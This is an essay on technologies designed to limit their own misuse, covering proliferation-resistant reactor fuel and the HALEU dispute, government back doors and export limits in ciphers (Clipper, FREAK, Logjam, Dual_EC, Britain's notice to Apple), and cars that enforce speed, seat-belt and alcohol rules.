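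The barrier that denatured uranium presents to weapons use depends heavily on its enrichment. A country without an enrichment plant would have to build one to bring the uranium to weapons grade, whatever level it starts from. For a country that already has a plant, starting with uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which international rules still class as low-enriched, saves nine-tenths of the enrichment work.

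### Research reactors

This barrier has been most successful in research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and make medical isotopes. Many originally ran on highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more), which was often suitable for weapons. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert them to low-enriched fuel.

The engineering problem is to keep enough uranium-235 in a small core. Replacing fuel enriched to 90 percent with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent takes more than four and a half times as much uranium to provide the same amount of uranium-235. The core has little room for it, so designers need denser fuel. American and Japanese researchers developed a uranium-molybdenum fuel for two cores at Kyoto University. A Korean institute made the powder, and a French company made the finished pieces.

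NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) gives the programme's total as 111 reactors converted or verified as shut down since 1978. This slightly overstates the number of reactors, because the 110th and 111th conversions were two cores of the same Kyoto facility. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reported that 33 countries and Taiwan no longer had any highly enriched uranium, and that nearly 7 tons had left civilian use. That would be about 250 significant quantities if all of it had been enriched to 90 percent, but the true number is probably lower because the fuels varied in enrichment.

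Some of these reactors closed instead of converting, perhaps for reasons unrelated to weapons. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives an IAEA count of 71 conversions and 28 closures, with 72 reactors still running on highly enriched uranium. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cites a combined 88 conversions and closures out of 200 reactors the programme had identified by then. Russia had more than 40 percent of the remaining reactors that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and some of the obstacles there were not technical.

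The programme had several advantages that a supplier of power reactors may lack. The owners mostly wanted neutrons, and a good replacement fuel let them continue their research. The amounts of fuel were small, and governments paid for much of the development. Once the old fuel was gone, a thief had nothing useful to steal, even if the site was poorly guarded. The National Academies prefer eliminating such fuel to guarding it, because guarding is only ever a temporary and imperfect solution.

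### The dispute over high-assay fuel

The new fuel for the Kyoto cores is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235, though some definitions start at 5 percent. In research reactors, it replaced highly enriched uranium, which is more dangerous. Many companies now want to use HALEU in far larger amounts in power reactors, where it would replace fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent.

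Kemp, Lyman and three other specialists argued in *Science* in June 2024 that high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) may be usable in a weapon without further enrichment, and that a single power reactor might contain enough for one. They wanted the US weapons laboratories to review the question and independent experts to check the result, because the Department of Energy was also paying to develop HALEU. Based on the evidence public at the time, they favoured either limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment or guarding large amounts of HALEU as strictly as weapons-grade uranium.

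Their history of the 20 percent line is useful whoever is right about the physics. In 1954, after studies at Los Alamos, the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly to keep down the cost of research reactors, but limited the quantities. Later rules for American users kept the 20 percent line but dropped the limit on quantity. Dropping that limit mattered little while HALEU went mainly to research reactors, which needed only small amounts. The new power reactors may need from several hundred kilograms to many tonnes.

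Cosgrove and Read replied that the article had applied a simple formula outside the conditions for which physicists derived it. They also objected to its use of 1984 congressional testimony from J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons theory at Los Alamos. Mark had said that a weapon was imaginable "on paper" down to 10 percent, but he had added that the penalties were "quite tremendous". Cosgrove and Read supported a review because nobody without access to classified information can determine how large those penalties are, but they objected to announcing the review's likely conclusion in advance.

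Their stronger argument concerns the drawbacks of a lower limit. Some designs use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium spheres with protective layers that can withstand the extreme temperatures of some accidents. The smaller reactors of this kind would not work with uranium enriched to 10 percent. Fast reactors that run on uranium need it enriched to more than 12 percent, so a limit might push their designers towards plutonium, which would do little to reduce the weapons risk. The *Science* article called the economic consequences of a limit "modest" for many designs, but supported this with the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. A limit meant to prevent weapons use could therefore rule out some of the reactors with the best safety features.

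The American Nuclear Society (2024), the profession's main body in the United States, argued that research reactors had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is weak evidence about power reactors, which would need the much larger quantities at issue in the article. The society's objection to a limit imposed by the United States alone is stronger, because other countries could keep the 20 percent threshold and sell HALEU reactors themselves.

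The two sides disagree about whether a country could skip enrichment altogether. If the *Science* paper is right, HALEU removes the main barrier even for a country with no enrichment plant. If its critics are right, such a country still faces that barrier, but one with a plant would save the large amount of enrichment work shown above, so the quantity of HALEU matters on either view.

### Official action since 2024

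NNSA did not adopt a lower limit. Its head, Hruby, wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025) that the agency had regularly evaluated HALEU's risks and was finalizing plans for a National Academies study. She added that such reports were largely classified. *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* (Maize) reports that the industry pushed back against an independent study.

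The government has meanwhile continued to expand the HALEU supply. It awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to produce the fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though the government's auditor, the GAO, found that supply might still fall short in the near term. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes a March 2026 shipment of 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility, which the Department of Energy will make available for advanced reactors. NNSA also dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry. This reduces the stock of more dangerous material, but the office responsible for nonproliferation now helps supply the disputed fuel.

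The rules on guarding HALEU may become stricter. American regulators categorize nuclear material by how useful it would be for a weapon. HALEU is at most in Category II, which requires guards to detect a theft early, while Category I requires them to prevent it. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) considered how much HALEU should count as Category I. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed keeping HALEU in Category II but requiring "prompt" rather than "early" detection. Licensees would also have to delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk.

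The commission justified this by citing changes in the threat since it wrote the Category II rules in 1979, but did not endorse the claim that HALEU is directly usable in weapons. It also said that existing licensees already met the proposed objectives, so the provision would mainly affect new plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the provision a "bright spot" in a rule that would otherwise weaken security at nuclear plants. Lyman, who works for the Union, had wanted the provision to go further. Better guards would not prevent misuse by a foreign government that owns the reactor and employs them.

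### What a determined government can undo

A government has time, engineers and legal control of the site, so it can separate plutonium from the materials designers left mixed with it, or alter a plant after the supplier leaves. The National Academies concluded that a highly motivated and technically capable state will overcome these technical barriers. Zentner adds that selling a supposedly resistant technology can still teach the buyer skills useful in a weapons programme. A terrorist group has fewer of a government's advantages, so the same barrier can be much more effective against theft.

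Designs that resist weapons use do least to restrain advanced industrial countries, which could undo them most easily. If only less advanced countries have to accept such designs, they will see this as discrimination. Pilat expected governments to accept mainly cheap measures that interfered little with running the plant.

Defenders of proliferation resistance mostly accept these limits. They argue that a good design adds steps to building a bomb, and that each step takes time and may be noticed. A country whose reactors use fuel enriched to 5 percent has to do three times as much enrichment for a bomb as one that starts from 20 percent. If it has no enrichment plant, it must build one, which intelligence agencies may find. The extra weeks or months help if other governments are watching and willing to act.

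Designers can also make inspection easier, which Pilat thought should be a priority. Drilling a hole in a finished wall for an IAEA camera can cost more than $100,000, according to NNSA, while changing the drawing before construction costs almost nothing. NNSA has helped ten American companies design for safeguards and security, and now also offers help with proliferation resistance, for example by arranging a reactor core so that it produces less plutonium.

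Some barriers, however, make inspection harder. Leaving plutonium mixed with highly radioactive elements discourages thieves, but the radiation interferes with the instruments inspectors use to measure how much plutonium is there.

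## Ciphers weakened or given back doors to limit their use

A reactor designer can make plutonium harder to extract without making a meltdown more likely. Cipher designers have less freedom, because a cipher's purpose is to keep out unauthorised readers. A back door for the police makes a cipher less safe unless its designers can be sure that nobody else will ever get in through it.

A weakness in a cipher can also be exploited more widely than a weakness in a reactor. Someone who finds a hole in a cipher can use it from another continent, against every copy of the product, often without leaving a trace. A government that takes plutonium from its own reactor has to process it with equipment that other countries may notice, and its success doesn't make plutonium in anyone else's reactor easier to take.

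Governments have sometimes weakened ciphers for everyone, as the United States did with its 40-bit export limit. They have also asked for "exceptional access", in which the cipher stays strong but authorised officials have a separate way to read messages. Critics call this a back door.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authority. NSA designed both the chip and its cipher, Skipjack, and kept the cipher secret (Landau, Kent and colleagues, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, 1994). Skipjack used an 80-bit key, which has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. The chip therefore offered much better protection than DES against everyone except the American government.

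The government would keep a copy of the key to each chip, an arrangement called key escrow. It split each chip's key into two parts, using the "exclusive or" operation that also appears in DES:

chip key = part 1 ⊕ part 2

NIST held one part of the chip key and the Treasury Department held the other. An official who saw only one part would learn nothing about the key, because each possible value of the other part gives a different key and all of these keys are equally likely.

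Two Clipper chips used a new session key for each call. At the start of the call, the caller's chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. According to a description that Metzger (1994) quoted on a mailing list, the field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the chip key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* lists the Justice Department as the agency responsible for the family key.

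To understand a call, the police would have to:

1. record it, including the access field
2. decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number
3. show both agencies their legal authority and obtain the two parts of the chip key
4. combine the parts and use the result to decrypt the session key
5. decrypt the call with the session key.

The cryptographer Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that anyone with the government's key could decrypt a call, however strong the cipher was. Each chip's key also never changed, so anyone who kept it after one investigation could decrypt every other call the chip had encrypted.

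### The flaw in the access field

The police needed callers to send a genuine access field, so the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call if the field's checksum was wrong. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a caller could get around this check. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random string of the right length would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A caller could test random strings on their own chip and send the first one that passed. The receiving chip would then work normally, but the police would recover only nonsense. At 25 tests a second, finding a string would take about 44 minutes on average, which is inconvenient for a phone call but less of a problem for email.

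This problem differed from the one most opponents of escrow feared. Blaze told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw would let two people talk without the police being able to understand them, but would not let an outsider break a coded conversation. Schneier describes another trick, in which a caller sends someone else's valid access field. The police would then attribute the call to the wrong person, and even an honest investigator's evidence could be challenged in court.

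A longer checksum would have solved the problem Blaze found. With 32 bits, the same 44-minute search would take more than five years. But although NSA had designed the chip and a few outside experts had reviewed the system, the flaw became public only after Blaze experimented with a prototype. This suggests that access systems are hard to get right, even for an agency with NSA's experience.

In its reply to Blaze, NIST (1994) said that escrow still achieved its basic aim of giving people very secure communications without ending lawful wiretaps. It pointed out that most Americans had almost no protection on their phones, and that private companies could choose whether to use the technology. This was a reasonable case for Clipper as an improvement on an unencrypted phone, but a weaker one for it as a way of catching criminals, who could choose a different product. To prevent that, the government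 would have had to restrict the alternatives. Industry executives told The New York Times they feared the federal standard was a first step towards requiring the technology in private products or exports.

The government adopted the standard ten months after announcing it, despite many objections, but few people outside government bought the phones. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a product whose keys were in Washington, and outsiders could not check a secret cipher. By the end of 1996 the administration was promoting key recovery instead. Clipper failed before the two agencies had millions of keys to protect, so it is weak evidence on whether they would have kept them safe.

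### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules provide better evidence of harm to ordinary users, though it took fifteen years to appear. Browsers and websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, and begin each connection by agreeing on a cipher. To comply with the American rules, the protocol's designers in the 1990s included export options that limited public keys to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than the 128-bit keys of an ordinary cipher because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key.

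The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and a later version of TLS dropped the export options, but programmers kept the options in their software so it would still work with old systems. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains why this seemed harmless. Modern browsers and servers were supposed to choose strong encryption when both supported it, experts thought hardly any servers still accepted export keys, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection seemed like too much work.

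In March 2015 researchers announced an attack, called FREAK, that showed all three assumptions were wrong. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes an attacker who can intercept traffic between a browser and a website. The browser asks for normal encryption, and the attacker changes the request to one for an export key. The website replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key but accepts it because of a bug in several widely used programs. The attacker then finds the two prime numbers the key was made from and can read and alter everything the user sends.

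Internet scans found that more than 25 percent of servers offering encrypted web pages still accepted these export keys. Among popular sites, the share was 10 percent, according to Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. Researchers broke such keys within hours on rented computers. Breaking the key for the NSA's own website cost about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). Servers often reused the same key for days, so an attacker could pay to break it once and intercept many connections.

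The second attack, Logjam, used export versions of the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key. Two people first choose a prime number *p* and another number *g*, both public. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, and both get the same result:

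(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, for example, secrets of 6 and 15 produce messages of 8 and 19, and both people calculate a shared key of 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work backwards to 6 or 15, which is easy with small numbers but extremely hard when *p* is long enough.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, exploited the fact that most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime *p*. They spent about a week of computing on each of the most common 512-bit primes, using thousands of processor cores for part of that time, and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 percent of those offering encrypted pages accepted export Diffie-Hellman, and 92 percent of the domains that accepted it used one of two primes. A week of computing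 could therefore endanger tens of thousands of sites.

Unlike FREAK, Logjam relied on a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed its prime but not its choice of cipher, so an attacker could make the browser accept a weak export prime as a normal one. The researchers also read their own test connections to the FBI's website, which until April 2015 used a 512-bit prime even for its normal encryption.

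Both papers show that users were exposed, but neither documents a theft. An attacker had to intercept the victim's traffic, which suited intelligence agencies better than ordinary criminals. The weak options existed only because of the export rules, though programmers were partly to blame for leaving the old code in place for fifteen years, especially for FREAK, which also needed a bug in the browser. Adrian and colleagues note that the rules' designers meant 512-bit keys to be breakable only by NSA, and that better algorithms and faster computers later made them breakable by university researchers. A limit intended for foreigners in the 1990s therefore put Americans at risk in 2015, long after it had stopped helping NSA with enforcement.

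### Dual_EC and trust in NIST

A cipher protects data only if attackers can't work out its key, and computers use random-number generators to make keys. If attackers can predict the generator's output, they can work out the key without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC.

Dual_EC uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then:

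d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

That person can multiply one output by *d* to learn the generator's next secret number, and from then on predict everything it produces. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker needs to try only 65,536 possibilities to fill them in.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had such a number, but the standard did not explain how NSA had chosen its points, so users could not rule it out. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which described an NSA programme to influence encryption standards and make commercial products easier to read. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it.

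The mathematics, NSA's role in the standard and the existence of the programme are well documented. Nobody has published the number *d* or shown that NSA used it, so NSA's knowledge of it is an inference, though a strong one. Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied intending to weaken anything.

A later case shows how someone else can take over such an access route. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for large computer networks, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC with Juniper's own *Q*, and that someone had replaced it with a different one in 2012. Anyone who knew *d* for the new point could have decrypted customers' private connections. The intruder only had to change *Q*, without stealing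 NSA's secret or even knowing whether NSA had one.

The damage to NIST's reputation extended beyond the Dual_EC generator. Adrian and colleagues recommended elliptic curves as the best long-term defence against attacks like Logjam, but noted that people distrusted NIST's curves because of NSA's influence, even though nobody knew of a weakness in them. NIST still had to consult NSA on civilian standards, and Dual_EC showed that users could be left less secure when a code-breaking agency helped write those standards.

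### Britain's orders to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the means to carry out lawful surveillance. The company usually can't reveal that it has received one. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had given Apple a notice about its online storage service, iCloud.

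Apple normally holds the keys to much of what people store in iCloud and can hand over data in response to a valid legal request. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* lists device backups, photos and notes among the data that British customers can no longer protect this way. Health data and messages between Apple devices remain end-to-end encrypted, which means only the users' devices have the keys.

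The first notice reportedly covered people outside Britain, and the government withdrew it after American objections. It then issued a notice limited to British users, according to IBTimes UK, and Apple filed a complaint in July 2026. The government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The judges also issued two secret judgments containing details they considered too damaging to publish (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

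The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice remains in force, and Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

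The government argues that a judge can already authorise the police to enter a house or open a parcel, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. For data under Apple's standard protection, this is fair. But it means the government has stopped British customers from using a safer product so that the police can keep their access, and those customers have to rely on Apple never losing control of the keys.

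In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could force messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. A service could do this by checking images on the sender's phone before encrypting them. This would leave the cipher intact but put a search system on the phone that its owner did not control. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position in November 2025, but wanted companies to be able to scan voluntarily. The Commission had also published a wider plan for police access to data in June 2025 and promised another on encryption.

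### Whether exceptional access always weakens security

Adding exceptional access to a system creates at least one more way to read a message. This can't make the message safer from eavesdroppers, and in practice it makes it somewhat less safe, though how much less is harder to determine. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of secretly copying one agency's keys. Over twenty years, the chance is about 18 percent. If two independent agencies each hold half of every key, as with Clipper, the chance that thieves get both halves over the same period is only about 3 percent. But if ten countries each have their own system of this kind, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 29 percent.

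These figures are invented, and nobody has enough experience to supply real ones, but they show why a careful design that may look acceptable for one country becomes dangerous when other governments copy it. Apple would also find it hard to refuse an authoritarian government something it had already built for a democratic one.

The best real-world evidence comes from telephone networks, where many countries require companies to build in wiretapping. In 2004 and 2005 intruders turned on the wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. In both cases spies benefited from systems that companies had built for lawful surveillance, although neither case involved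 stolen escrow keys.

Defenders of exceptional access can reply that people already accept it on a large scale. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is off by default, so Apple holds the keys to many customers' backups around the world, which helps people who forget their passwords. If provider-held keys always led to disaster, much of online storage would already have failed. This is a good argument against treating every form of access as equally reckless, but a weaker one for denying stronger protection to a journalist or a company that needs it.

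Another reply is that access can be targeted without a master key. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation, much as it adds a new member to a group chat. The company would leave the cipher unchanged and have to act separately in each case. Critics answered that the company would need software that could hide from users who was in a conversation. Anyone who took control of that software could also add themselves secretly, and users would have less reason to trust the list of members, which protects them against impostors. The proposal is safer than keeping a copy of every key, but it still builds a rule about police access into the security system.

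Lawful hacking avoids this by leaving the design alone. The police get a warrant and break into a suspect's device through a flaw that already exists. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case after paying an outside company to unlock the phone. In 2020 French and Dutch police read messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, after the French put software on its users' phones. Europol later attributed more than 6,500 arrests worldwide to the operation. These cases show that the police can sometimes defeat strong encryption without weakening it for everyone, though the EncroChat operation was hardly targeted, since the software went to tens of thousands of phones.

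Police forces object that hacking is slow and expensive, and that a small force may not be able to do it. They have found it hard to show how many cases they lose to encryption. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. News reports put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000, but that figure does not measure how many investigations failed as a result.

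Lawful hacking fits the separation between technical safety and use governance fairly well, because engineers can keep fixing every flaw they find while judges decide whom the police may hack. Safety and governance conflict again when a government finds a flaw and keeps it secret instead of telling the manufacturer. The NSA did this with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and a month later criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers did not yet have it.

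## Vehicles that enforce traffic rules on their drivers

Carmakers can build in a limit on use without making a car's brakes or crumple zone less effective, whereas adding a back door to a cipher weakens the cipher itself. But to enforce a traffic rule, a car has to detect facts that police officers and courts usually establish, such as the speed limit on a road or the amount of alcohol in someone's blood. If its sensors are wrong, the car can leave a sober person stranded or let a drunk one drive.

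A seat-belt chime only warns the driver. Some speed-control systems stiffen the accelerator pedal or cut the engine's power, but the driver can override them by pressing harder. The strictest devices keep the engine from starting, or hold the car below a set speed whatever the driver does.

| Device | Who sets the rule | What the car must sense | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt reminder (warning) | The vehicle regulator requires the chime; states require belt use | Whether someone is in the seat and has fastened the belt | Occupants, who hear a needless chime or get no reminder |
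| Intelligent speed assistance (warning or resistance) | Road authorities set the limit; the European Union requires the device | The car's speed and the limit on that road | The driver, who must obey the real limit whatever the display shows |
| Speed governor (fixed maximum) | A city, in the 1923 proposal | Only how fast the car or engine is going | A driver who urgently needs to go faster |
| Alcohol interlock (no start) | A court or licensing agency, for one offender | Alcohol in a breath sample | The offender if the reading is too high; other road users if it is too low |
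| Impaired-driving detection in every new car (no start or limited driving) | Congress and the federal vehicle regulator | Alcohol or signs of impairment, without a deliberate test | Any sober driver, or other road users |

### Cincinnati's vote on speed governors

In 1917, Cincinnati set speed limits of 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential districts. Motorists generally ignored them, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Some residents concluded that the car itself would have to enforce a limit. Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour.

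Supporters presented the vote in November 1923 as a matter of life and death. Opponents, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the city's labour council, warned that the law would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a governor would not limit the speed of a car coasting downhill in neutral.

The proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, getting a third as many votes as it had signatures. Its opponents had raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, about five times as much as its supporters. The supporters' whole budget came from one businessman, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Money probably mattered, but the proposal was also crude. The governor would have imposed the same limit on every street, allowing 25 miles per hour past a school but not 26 on an empty road at night.

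In a national survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs still favoured governors and 161 opposed them. But Norton argues that the Cincinnati campaign, more than any other experience, taught the car industry and motoring clubs to fight for the car's place in the city. They promoted the view that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety, and they helped spread the insult "jaywalker".

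### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Fifty years later the federal government required a stricter device, which reached millions of cars. No state law yet required adults to wear seat belts. NHTSA first let carmakers install a buzzer and a flashing light, but drivers defeated these by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them.

From August 1973, cars without air bags or automatic belts had to have an interlock. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only after sensors detected that someone had sat in a front seat and then pulled out or fastened the belt, so a belt fastened before the driver sat down no longer counted.

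NHTSA had done little testing. In the one study of the interlock it had funded, people driving rental cars wore belts on 23 percent of trips with no device, about 50 percent with a buzzer and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

Belt use was much higher with the interlock at first. Observers in nineteen cities found about 67 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer. A separate study of several other cities found 59 percent, compared with the same 28 percent. These gains shrank as owners disconnected the interlock. The federal standard did little to stop them because it applied only to new vehicles, as Dyson (1974) told a member of Congress in an NHTSA letter,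 *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*.

Many other owners complained to Congress. The belts were clumsy and the seat sensors unreliable, so a driver could buckle up and still be unable to start the car. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill by Congressman Louis Wyman of New Hampshire to ban the requirement. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. Carmakers could still install an interlock voluntarily, but it no longer counted towards meeting the standard, as NHTSA explained in another letter.

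The replacement was a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, and it had almost no effect. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers without one. Congress dropped the eight-second limit in 2012, but NHTSA still cannot require an interlock.

The Transportation Research Board concluded that a device has to be annoying enough to make people act but not so annoying that they disable it or get it banned. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on the design. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80 percent of people in an IIHS survey accepted a gearshift interlock, which lets the engine run but keeps the car parked. Only 32 percent favoured an ignition interlock.

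### Intelligent speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in modern cars can apply a different limit to each road, which Cincinnati's speed governor could not do. ISA typically combines a camera that reads road signs with satellite positioning and a digital map of speed limits. The software compares the limit with the car's speed and responds if the driver exceeds it.

The European Union required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, manufacturers can choose among four responses to speeding: a sound, a vibration, pressure from the accelerator pedal, or automatic speed control. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European road-safety group ETSC favours systems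 that cut engine power at the speed limit. The driver can override these by pushing the accelerator further down.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). If a numbered sign and the map disagree, the sign takes precedence. The driver can switch ISA off for a journey, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Because signs may be missing, vandalised or hidden by bad weather, the regulation describes ISA as a "best-effort" aid and makes the driver responsible for obeying the real limit. Traffic law therefore remains unchanged, and a driver who gets a speeding ticket cannot blame the display.

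Even a small reduction in speed could save many lives. Researchers often use a rule of thumb from the Swedish analyst Göran Nilsson, in which deaths change with the fourth power of average speed:

deaths after / deaths before = (speed after / speed before)⁴

If average speed falls by 5 percent, deaths fall by 19 percent, because 0.95⁴ is 0.81. Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that fatal crashes in Britain would fall by 18 percent if every car advised its driver of the limit, and by 37 percent if no car could exceed it. The effect of the European system lies between these estimates, depending on which response the manufacturer chooses and how often drivers switch the system off.

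Trials support the prediction that drivers slow down. New York City put speed limiters with an override button in some of its own vehicles, and federal researchers found that drivers spent 64 percent less time at more than 11 miles per hour over the limit. But those drivers worked for the city, which could see their records. Private owners may be less tolerant of the devices, especially noisy ones. ETSC cites a carmakers' survey in which drivers said they would be 90 percent likely to switch off a system that used sound. The carmakers had an interest in that result, but ETSC, which wants stricter devices, drew the same conclusion and opposed sound-only warnings.

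False warnings give drivers another reason to switch ISA off. To pass the European test, a car must show the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance driven. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also checked whether cars showed the correct limit each time it changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that an MG ZS showed the correct limit for 91.3 percent of the distance but at only 74.3 percent of the changes. The figures for a BMW i5 were 98.39 and 90.3 percent. Some cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 miles per hour.

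Measuring accuracy by distance hides these errors because long stretches of motorway have few signs. Suppose a car drives 46 km on a motorway with one limit, then 4 km through a town where the limit changes four times. If it identifies only the motorway limit correctly, it is still right for 92 percent of the distance and passes, despite missing four of the five limits, all in the area with the most pedestrians.

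The United States has no such requirement. Its National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommended one in 2023, according to Streetsblog USA's *Three Ways America Could Import Europe's New Speed Limiter Law* (2024). The article cites a study in which more than 60 percent of American drivers said they would accept ISA that only warned them, and nearly as many said they would accept a version that slowed the car.

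### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

American courts and licensing agencies require some people convicted of drunk driving to use an alcohol interlock, which the driver blows into before starting the car. Any alcohol in the breath reacts in a fuel cell and produces a small electric current, which the device uses to measure the amount. The engine will not start if the reading is above a set level, usually well below the legal limit for other drivers. The device also requires new samples during the journey, so that a sober friend can't start the car and leave. If the driver fails a later test, the interlock records it and may sound the horn, but it does not stop the engine in traffic.

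The best evidence that interlocks work comes from a randomised trial in Maryland, which Kenneth Beck and colleagues published in 1999. They studied 1,387 people with several alcohol-related driving offences. Within a year, 2.4 percent of those assigned to the interlock programme had committed another such offence, compared with 6.7 percent of the others. The difference largely disappeared after the programme ended. Randy Elder and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2011 review of fifteen studies. Drivers with an interlock had about two-thirds fewer recorded repeat offences than offenders who had never had one, but the rates were similar after the interlock was removed.

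Interlocks therefore prevent drunk driving while they are installed, but do little to change the driver's habits. This is a good reason to leave them in for longer or to combine them with treatment for alcohol dependence. It does little to show that interlocks are a failure, since they can't be expected to work after they are removed.

The larger limitation of these interlocks is that they reach only drivers the police have already caught. In American crash records, typically fewer than a tenth of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes had been convicted of drunk driving in the previous few years. Even a perfect interlock on every convicted driver's car would not prevent most of these deaths.

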